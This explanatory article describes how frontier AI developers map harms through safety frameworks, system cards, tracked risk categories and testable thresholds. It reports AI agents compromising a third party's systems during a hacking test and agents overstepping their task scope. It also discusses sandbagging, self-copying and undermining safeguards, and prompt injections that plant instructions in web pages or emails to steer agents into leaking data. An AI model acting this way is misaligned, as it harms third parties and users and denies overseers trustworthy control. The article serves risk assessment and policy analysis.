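# The risk surface of a frontier AI model: how developers map the harms a system can enable

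## What is the risk surface of an AI model?

The risk surface of an AI model is the full set of ways the model could lead to severe harm in a given deployment. The idea matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single frontier model can write software, explain virology and operate a computer, so its dangers, unlike a chainsaw's, do not come from one intended use. Before releasing one, a developer has to work out which harms the model could bring about, who would have to do what for each to happen, and at which steps the model would make a difference.

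The term "risk surface" has been applied to AI models since at least March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* said in a long safety appendix that GPT-4's additional capabilities "lead to new risk surfaces". The report did not define the phrase. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts to probe the model, from fields including education, law, biological risk and nuclear risk. The areas explored included false statements, privacy, disinformation, weapons proliferation, cybersecurity, economic effects and overreliance. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The same concern applies to every later map of this kind, since testers can only probe for risks that someone has thought of.

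"Risk surface" never became a technical term, and people use it loosely. Developers now mostly use other terms, and they cover a narrower range of harms than OpenAI's 2023 list did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts severe harms into "risk domains", classes of harm that the company assesses together. OpenAI uses "categories", as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models uses "threat models", which describe who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where the AI would help. "Risk surface" is still a useful name for the whole range of harms that these terms divide up.

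Most of what the public knows about such assessments comes from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its safety tests and safeguards. In an early one, published as an appendix on GPT-4, OpenAI explained that it often analyzed the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models at once. The EU's Code of Practice requires documents much like safety frameworks and system cards, which it calls Frameworks and Model Reports, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

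### Attack surfaces, capabilities and past harms

Security engineers have a similar-sounding but better-defined term, *attack surface*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an AI system, RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists the documents the system retrieves, the tools it can run, the code that joins its parts, its logins and permissions, the servers that host it, and any software that takes in its output.

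These are all ways of doing something to the system. A risk surface covers the harm that someone, or the model itself, could do to the rest of the world through the system. If a developer fixed every security flaw, the attack surface would shrink to almost nothing, but a subscriber could still log in with his own password and ask for help with a nerve agent. An attack on the system can also be one step in a larger harm. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, can use all of its capabilities without the developer's monitoring.

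A list of a model's capabilities is also not enough to describe its risk surface. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. Better tools can make the combined system more capable while the underlying model hardly changes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. However well a model writes, it cannot email anyone without access to email, and it cannot rent itself more computers without the means to open a cloud account. Risk also depends on propensity, which is how likely a model is to do something, as distinct from whether it can. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU Code makes developers examine propensities and affordances alongside capabilities. This seems right, because two models with equal hacking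 skill pose different risks if one of them tends to ignore restrictions.

Finally, a record of past harms covers only pathways that someone or something has already taken. A developer that waited for incidents would learn about the worst pathways last. Such a record can also include entries that are not harms in the strict sense. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch of a model, and the stated reason for including it is what the model can do. Past events do still help with the mapping. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working through a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test that the company then built to see whether a model would try something similar.

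### The parts of a harm pathway

A harm pathway is a specific sequence of steps that ends in harm. It needs an actor (a person or the model itself), a capability, access and tools, a target, and a harm of some size.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is one example. It is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the top level of its framework, in cybersecurity. OpenAI found that, in a test against a hardened browser, Astra discovered unknown flaws and combined them so that opening an HTML file was enough to let an attacker run commands on the computer. A pathway to harm could start with a criminal who wants other people's data. He needs an account that lets him use the capability, and probably a terminal, a text window for running commands, where the model can test its code. The target is anyone who uses the browser. The severity of the harm depends on how many users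 open the file and what their computers control.

Removing any one part closes this pathway. Vetting customers addresses the actor, refusals and limits on tools cut off access, and repairing the software removes the target. When Astra found two unknown flaws in a separate test, for example, OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. Safety frameworks cover a harm only if it is large enough. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, focuses on "severe, large-scale harms to people, property, and society". Helping someone cheat in an exam is also harmful, but these frameworks are not designed to prevent it.

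### Misuse, misalignment and the effect of safeguards

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using the model. Google includes misuse of stolen models as well as deployed ones. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developer or user, and it can cause harm even when no one involved is malicious. xAI similarly distinguishes malicious use from loss of control.

For Astra, OpenAI planned against both, and pointed out that a misaligned model could cause harm during internal development as well as after release. So part of the risk surface exists before any customer uses the model. OpenAI had a recent reason to take this seriously, because it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it hardened its infrastructure.

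Some cases fit neither heading well. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent working for an innocent user follows them. The attacker is misusing the model in a sense, though he isn't its user. An agent that buys the wrong product has simply made a mistake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats prompt injections, mistakes and harmful requests from users as separate risks, which is probably more useful than putting every case under one of two headings.

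Safeguards are measures that lower these risks, including training a model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs with smaller programs called classifiers, limiting access, monitoring use, and securing the weights. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains with them. To estimate inherent risk, a developer needs a version of the model that will not refuse. OpenAI based many of its statements about GPT-4's dangers on an early version with minimal safety measures, and Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version for some of its tests. Inherent and residual risk can differ greatly. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. With safeguards, the company judges the catastrophic risk in this category low, "but still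 not negligible".

Inherent risk still depends on assumptions about tools. A model that only produces text would look safer than the products people will build on it, so Google tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that those products are likely to add.

The same model can be released with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with blocks on risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users access to Mythos, which has looser blocks. This difference in safeguards substantially changes how the model can be misused but has little effect on its own inclinations. Anthropic wrote that alignment would be similar in the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the underlying model was the same.

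### One model in four deployments

Imagine that a developer has trained one model and is considering four ways of offering it.

| Deployment | Pathways it opens | Safeguards it removes or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Advice, code and persuasion that a person then acts on | None |
| Agent with a terminal | Attacks and errors that the model carries out itself; hijacking through web pages and emails | The human step between answer and action |
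| Fine-tuning open to customers | Customers adding harmful skills, or wearing down refusals by accident | Refusal training |
| Downloadable weights | All of the above, out of the developer's sight | Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and recall, along with refusals |

In the chat service, the model only writes answers, so someone else has to culture the pathogen or run the code. Each exchange also passes through the developer's computers, where a classifier can block it and staff can close the account. The chat service still leaves serious pathways to harm open, especially for a user who has nearly everything they need except knowledge.

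A terminal and a browser let the model take the remaining steps itself. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it warned that prompt injections could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch sensitive data and send it out. The model on its own resisted 67% of these attempts, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing agent. As further safeguards, OpenAI restricted the terminal to limited network requests, such as downloading images or certain datasets, required the agent to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and switched off the product's memory so that an attacker could not extract its contents.

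A later product shows the same effect with the model held fixed. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries over Astra's capability ratings unchanged, yet the company ran a new set of tests. It sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of them attacks, and recorded no successful attack. But dots moderately overstepped the scope of their task in 8.6% of samples when five other tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. OpenAI saw no severe breaches in that test. A list of Astra's capabilities would not have shown this tendency to overstep.

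Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model it hosts keeps its monitoring and classifiers, but can no longer assume that the model behaves as it did in testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to evidence that even harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records might, without noticing, end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. OpenAI explicitly excluded custom fine-tuning from the scope of its GPT-4 system card, so the card's findings cannot be assumed to apply to a fine-tuned version.

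Publishing the weights enlarges the risk surface most. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that users can switch off any safety tool outside the model and train away the refusals inside it. People have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled in this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that nobody can withdraw all the copies or make sure that each one receives a safety update. Refusal training still hinders casual users, but for anyone willing to train the model further, residual risk is close to inherent risk.

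Not every open release is dangerous. A risk surface shows which pathways to harm exist, but not how likely or how harmful each one is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, judged that its release added little risk because the model's abilities were limited and comparable open models already existed. The study also warned that a series of such releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to dangerous levels of capability. Open weights also have benefits, such as letting outside researchers study a near-frontier model directly.

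Google first identifies the risks that could be severe, then assesses inherent risk by testing whether the model has the capabilities those harms would require. Next, it applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Google repeats this process at various points in a model's development, before and after deployment.

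## How do developers decide which harms to track?

A frontier model could contribute to many more harms than any developer can test for in depth, so each developer tracks only a short list. Google draws on its own risk catalogues and outside research, looks at what its models can do and tend to do, and picks the domains where it thinks severe harm is most likely. It does not say exactly what would lead it to add a new domain.

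OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category. For each Tracked Category, OpenAI identifies how the harm could occur, sets capability thresholds and tests new frontier models against them. It commits not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until safeguards are in place. Other teams at OpenAI may still work on harms outside these categories, but those harms have no thresholds that could delay a release.

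Since April 2025, OpenAI's Tracked Categories have been biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches the High level in self-improvement needs only stronger security. The safeguards OpenAI must apply to a model that might act on its own therefore depend partly on the model's hacking ability.

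### OpenAI's five criteria

To become a Tracked Category, a risk has to be:

- *plausible*: OpenAI can trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm;
- *measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm;
- *severe*: at least one believable threat model ends in severe harm;
- *net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator;
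- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the damage at once, or it is bound to follow because no workable remedy exists.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A bombing that killed 300 people would not meet this threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

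Whether a risk is "net new" depends on the baseline, and OpenAI's example is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A risk can therefore still count as new after a rival has released a model that creates it. Because the last criterion contains an "or", a harm that builds up over years still meets it if nothing can be done to stop the harm.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework, published two months earlier, with informing these criteria. Meta had used four similar tests, without one for measurability.

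OpenAI explains its reasoning most directly for AI self-improvement. The company thinks AI capabilities could plausibly start to advance very fast and become hard to follow. It considers this danger new and the damage possibly irreversible. Faster research would cause harm indirectly. OpenAI worries that dangerous abilities would appear faster than its staff could find and contain them, and that people could lose control of the system. It can therefore count a harm as severe even when its cause is indirect, which matters for persuasion.

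### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and the company tested its models for it. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, just over the threshold, after a study in which AI-written political texts outdid human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the new version, described the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The blogger Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

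OpenAI says its framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company did not publish how it judged persuasion against each criterion, so the following is a reconstruction.

Persuasion is a barely plausible route to mass harm. A government might use a model to hold private conversations with millions of people in a neighbouring country and stir up ethnic violence. But the violence would happen only if a great many people decided to take part, and each of them would also be listening to relatives, preachers and the news.

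The harm from persuasion is only partly measurable. Researchers can ask people what they think of a policy before and after they talk to a model. It is much harder to say what a shift of a few points on a survey would mean for an election, let alone for a massacre. Such surveys therefore don't meet OpenAI's criterion, which calls for tests that closely follow the severe harm.

Severity is the criterion that persuasion most clearly fails. The fear people voice most often is that AI will corrupt elections. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and economic damage, and a stolen election, though a grave wrong, need not involve any of them.

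Persuasion fits OpenAI's "net new" criterion better than the long history of propaganda suggests, because the wording allows for novelty in scale and cost. A model can argue individually with a million voters. By 2021 several governments already employed people to argue online under false names, but a troll farm could not have afforded the staff to do so at that scale.

As for the last criterion, opinions usually shift slowly, which gives journalists, opponents and online platforms time to respond. Elections are an exception, because the winner usually stays in office even if voters learn months later that a campaign deceived them.

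If this is right, OpenAI took persuasion off its list mainly because of how it defines severe harm, and partly because it assumes society can repair the damage. The company could put persuasion back by counting harm to democratic institutions, without learning anything new about its models. Its decision is also hard to reconcile with tracking self-improvement, since both lead to mass harm indirectly. The best defence of treating them differently is that the public can see and answer propaganda, whereas research inside a company could suddenly accelerate without anyone outside knowing.

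OpenAI still treats persuasion as a source of harm. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert attempts to sway the public. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops technical labels showing where an image or video came from, and it has supported bills on such labelling in Florida and California. It believes many of these problems need society-wide remedies.

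### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough to track, and the harm they cause is instantaneous. But they don't meet the criterion of measurability, and perhaps not the criterion that AI must add to the risk.

Basic facts about nuclear bomb design are public, but the detailed knowledge needed to build a working weapon is secret. OpenAI therefore says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a model confidently explained a step in the design, a tester without clearance couldn't check it against the secret information to tell whether it was a real shortcut or nonsense. A developer that did find out might be holding information illegally.

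Access to materials also affects how plausible a harm is. Building a nuclear weapon takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium, specialised equipment and expertise in ballistics. A model can't supply the uranium or plutonium, so the causal path is less plausible for a small group than the path to a biological weapon, where living material can multiply. A state with its own nuclear programme has less trouble getting materials, but it has its own physicists, so a model's help might not be net new. The troubling cases are in between, such as a state with some material but too few experts.

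In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to what it calls a Research Category, a second list for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models for them, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". The company had previously tracked nuclear risk together with chemical and biological risk, so the move took nuclear weapons out of the part of the framework with thresholds. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do. It says it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if it found a model that could give meaningful help.

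Radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb packed with radioactive material, are grouped with nuclear weapons but pose a separate problem. They don't need a nuclear chain reaction, so the technical barriers are lower. But OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe and gives them priority.

Developers can get around part of the secrecy by working with a government. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Such a classifier helps a developer notice people seeking a weapon, but it does not measure how much the model could help them.

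The Research list also includes four behaviours of models themselves: acting for long periods without direction, underperforming on purpose in tests, copying themselves and surviving without help, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI keeps abilities on this list either because they need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or because they do no direct damage but could weaken the safeguards that the company relies on elsewhere. For instance, a model that hides its hacking ability in a test makes its cybersecurity rating unreliable.

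### What each developer tracks

Anthropic organises its policy differently, devoting a large part of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to the company's risk reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings and describes new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic put three versions of the policy into force between late April and early July 2026, and still listed the last of these, version 3.4, as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

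The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025. The laboratory then used it to assess models in seven areas.

| Developer | Edition | Harms on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment |
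| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026, and the August risk report | Among others: biological and chemical weapons; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated AI research |
| Meta | First edition, February 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use, including biological, chemical and cyber attacks; loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | July 2025 | Cyberattack; biological and chemical weapons; persuasion and manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion between AI systems |

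The entries for Meta, xAI and the Shanghai laboratory show editions from 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

Every developer in the table includes biological and chemical weapons. These easily meet OpenAI's criteria because a pathogen can kill thousands, nobody can recall it, and testers can check what a model knows about growing it. The lists differ most on harms that come from the model's own behavior. Shanghai's deception, self-replication and collusion would all fit under xAI's "loss of control", so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much a developer covers. Google, for example, treats a model's ability to do AI research as a risk factor in many pathways because it makes both misuse and misalignment harder to manage. Whether each entry has a test and a consequence attached matters more than the number of entries.

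In version 3.1, Google also began to track some risks that are significant but not severe, using what it calls Tracked Capability Levels. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another covers models that can understand their surroundings and get past basic oversight. A developer that sets only one high threshold may have no formal plan for harms just below it, and these lower levels reduce that problem. Google has not set a lower level for manipulation.

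OpenAI's list is the oldest of the three leading American developers' current lists, and the company has said it will change its framework. When OpenAI wrote the 2025 version, it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach which "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026) reported the plan the same day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

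OpenAI mainly described a change in safeguards, especially during training, and announced no new category. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still assesses the same three categories. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally after rating it High in self-improvement. OpenAI had added that category nineteen months earlier, when it expected to need it for future models, and the decision now looks sensible.

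### How law changes the list

Developers no longer choose their lists entirely for themselves. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term takes in large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

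- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. A corrupted election can qualify, because the definition of systemic risk does not depend on the number of deaths or the amount of money lost.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person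 did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on California's list and would be hard to fit in, because someone who spreads lies through millions of conversations over a year hasn't caused a "single incident". OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable has much the same effect.

California's definition, though, sets a much lower threshold for the number of victims than OpenAI's. Suppose a man used a model's expert advice to release a nerve agent in a railway station, and 200 people died. The death toll would be four times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but it would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims. The difference may matter less in practice, since a model able to help kill 200 people with a nerve agent could probably help kill more. But it affects which threat models a developer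 has to write down.

OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, and it covers the same four headings as the EU Code. At its launch, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company now has two lists, and only the legal one has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework, appears on the legal list as one source of loss of control.

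The two documents also use different thresholds. In the legal document, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. California's statute uses similar wording but also counts serious injuries.

How much the law changed in substance varied by risk. For loss of control, OpenAI set out three tiers of capability, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. It calls most of this exploratory, except the part on self-improvement. OpenAI put nuclear weapons back under a main heading, but the tiers that involve real danger refer only to biological and chemical threats, and it repeats almost word for word its earlier explanation of why nuclear work is hard to study. Manipulation has a heading but no tiers. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but its approach to assessing manipulation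 is still at an early stage.

The law has therefore expanded OpenAI's published list of risks more than its testing. The longer list still has some value, because a regulator can ask a company what it has done about a risk it has named, and a company that has done nothing will find that harder to admit the second time it is asked.

### The dispute over manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own, and kept it in the 2026 version. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change significantly.

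The two companies agree on more than this suggests. Google also thinks that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it argues against very costly security for the weights of a manipulative model. OpenAI uses similar considerations to decide whether to track a risk at all. They disagree mostly about how to handle a harm that is slow and partly reparable. Google would still test for the ability to manipulate before release, while OpenAI would rather watch for abuse afterwards.

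OpenAI has a reasonable case. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a way of reaching it, and testing the model alone doesn't measure any of these. A model's ability to persuade also reveals little about how people will use it. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A developer that set a limit on persuasive ability might have blocked a model for being good at talking people out of false beliefs. Monitoring can detect signs of an influence operation that a test can't, such as 500 accounts requesting the same argument in different voices.

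But there is also growing evidence that testers can learn useful things before release. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. Participants gave their opinion before and after talking with a model. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making the models larger or giving them personal details about the participant mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

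These results are from 2025, and the models have improved greatly since. The experiments also measured opinions on a survey, not actions such as voting or rioting. They still show that a developer who tests only the standard version of a model could badly underestimate what a determined propagandist could do with it.

The Shanghai laboratory went further and sorted models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. In its 2025 assessment, most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. None reached yellow for cyberattack. The zones may not be comparable across such different harms, but it is still odd that several other developers leave out an area in which most models had already passed an early warning line.

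Monitoring after release is also no help once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. For an open-weight model, testing before release is one of the few chances to find a problem while the developer can still act on it.

The tests are still worth running, even though OpenAI is probably right that monitoring is the better defence against influence operations on its own service. They are fairly cheap by industry standards, and a developer could use the results to decide how closely to monitor a new model or whether to let customers train it further. Google's exploratory threshold leaves room for this without specifying how many points on a survey amount to a catastrophe, which no one knows.

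### Harms that are hard to measure

Measurability is the most contentious of OpenAI's criteria because it depends on the state of testing rather than the severity of the danger. Critics can point to nuclear weapons, where OpenAI accepts that the harm could be enormous but sets no threshold, partly because the knowledge needed to test for it is secret.

The criterion also creates a bad incentive, because developers decide how much to spend on building tests. If a harm stays off the main list until someone can measure it, a company can avoid dealing with it by not building the tests. Tests can also go unbuilt without any bad faith, because staff naturally work first on the categories that can delay a launch.

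OpenAI could reply that a threshold is useless if no one can tell when a model has crossed it. Suppose the company promised not to release any model able to destabilise a democracy. Without a test, managers who wanted to ship a model could call it safe, worried employees could disagree, and neither side could prove its case. The rule would apply only if the worried employees won the argument. A company that makes such promises may also come to treat its other thresholds as negotiable. On this view, a Research Category is the honest place for a danger that no one yet knows how to test for, and OpenAI can promote it later. It plans to do that with models' ability to copy themselves and survive, if a model turns out to have it.

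This reply is persuasive about thresholds, but it doesn't show that measurement should decide what gets on the list. Even in the categories OpenAI tracks, measurement is looser than the criterion implies. Its automated tests measure stand-ins for the danger, such as whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and the final decision is a judgement on all the evidence. Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a quiz about laboratory work can stand in for a biological attack, then a change of opinion in an experiment might stand in for manipulation, at least as a warning sign. The link from the stand-in to mass death is weaker for manipulation, but that concerns how severe the harm is, not whether it can be measured.

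Developers can also act when their tests are inconclusive. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had. This rule is sensible when the test for a grave harm is uncertain, but at present it would be too strict for nuclear weapons. A developer that can't run the test at all could never rule anything out, so it would have to treat every model as dangerous.

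Developers would do better to choose which harms to track by severity and plausibility, then use measurability to decide what to do about each one. For a grave risk with no reliable test, they could set a deadline for producing one and take precautions that don't depend on a score, such as refusing detailed questions about weapon design. OpenAI already takes such precautions. It also reviews its Research Categories periodically, but it sets no deadline for producing tests, so nuclear risk can stay there for as long as the necessary knowledge remains secret.

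## How is a feared harm turned into a threshold that can be tested?

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category to test, so a developer has to decide which capabilities would raise the danger and how to test for them. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. METR describes a capability threshold as the point where an ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

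To turn a feared harm into a testable threshold, the developer writes a threat model, breaks it into a harm pathway, and finds the steps that stop most people today. It then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to get an attacker past those steps, and chooses tests that stand in for those abilities.

### From threat model to test

For example, Murray, Quarks and colleagues set out a detailed threat model for ransomware in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a project led by SaferAI. The actor is a gang of about ten people who rent their malicious software from a larger criminal group. The target is a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a known flaw in the firm's internet-facing software, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems, and demands money to unlock them and keep the data private. This much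 detail is necessary because an AI model that greatly helped such a gang might be useless to a lone teenager, and might add nothing to what a military hacking unit can already do.

Analysts next break the attack into steps. Murray and colleagues did this using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The gang has to find a victim, get in, run its own code, gain an administrator's rights, move to other machines, collect the data and send it out, and encrypt what is left. Analysts can also use a fault tree, which works back from the disaster to everything that could have caused it, or an event tree, which follows the possible consequences of one event. Both techniques come from other high-risk industries (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

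Many steps in such a chain are hardly worth testing. Once the gang has an administrator's rights, it collects the firm's files about 90% of the time, so even a brilliant assistant could add little. Moving to other machines works about 65% of the time, which leaves more room for help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a study that used resources to find the bottlenecks instead. It counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources an attack needed, and then measured how much AI reduced that amount.

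The developer can now define the threshold by what a model would have to do, and OpenAI defined its High threshold for cybersecurity in almost exactly this way. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The smallest set of abilities that enables a harm can also include several that are fairly harmless on their own. For example, a gang whose model finds flaws but can't write working attack code would still need an expert.

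Choosing the tests is usually the weakest part of the process, and the final scores don't show how well each test fits the step it stands for. Murray and colleagues used BountyBench, a set of tasks that includes attacks on public-facing applications, for the step of getting in, and the match is fairly close. They used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, for moving across a network, but admitted that neither test fitted well. They also used Cybench for the extortion step because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but acknowledged that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either test.

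The wording of a threshold can also make it hard to test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how the leading developers phrase theirs. It reports that Anthropic, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, found it hard to say with confidence whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Read literally, the upper threshold was passed if a model would give "significant help" to certain weapon makers, and Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did. The company thought this reading missed the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text. It may well be right, but outsiders will find it hard to check a threshold that the developer does not apply as written.

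### Uplift and its baseline

Almost any useful tool helps criminals a little, so developers measure uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and that 15 in 100 could complete it if they also had the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a tripling. A tester who gave the comparison group no tools would get a larger but less informative number, because it would include the help that textbooks and a search engine already provide.

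For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. These are similar now but could diverge, because OpenAI's date is fixed while Google's baseline presumably includes any newer technology that isn't generative AI.

Both baselines guard against risk that builds up gradually across releases. A developer that compares each new model only with the one before could miss this increase. If ten models in a row each made attackers 10% more effective, no single release would look alarming, but by the tenth, attackers would be about 2.6 times as effective as at the start. A separate comparison, with models that rivals have already released, measures marginal risk, which a developer considers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

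An old baseline is difficult to measure, though. Testers can forbid the comparison group to use AI, but it is hard to find people in 2026 who still look things up the way people did in 2021. Historical data can also include the effects of AI. Murray and colleagues meant their baseline to describe crime with little or no AI, but much of their data comes from 2023 to 2025, when some criminals had already started using it.

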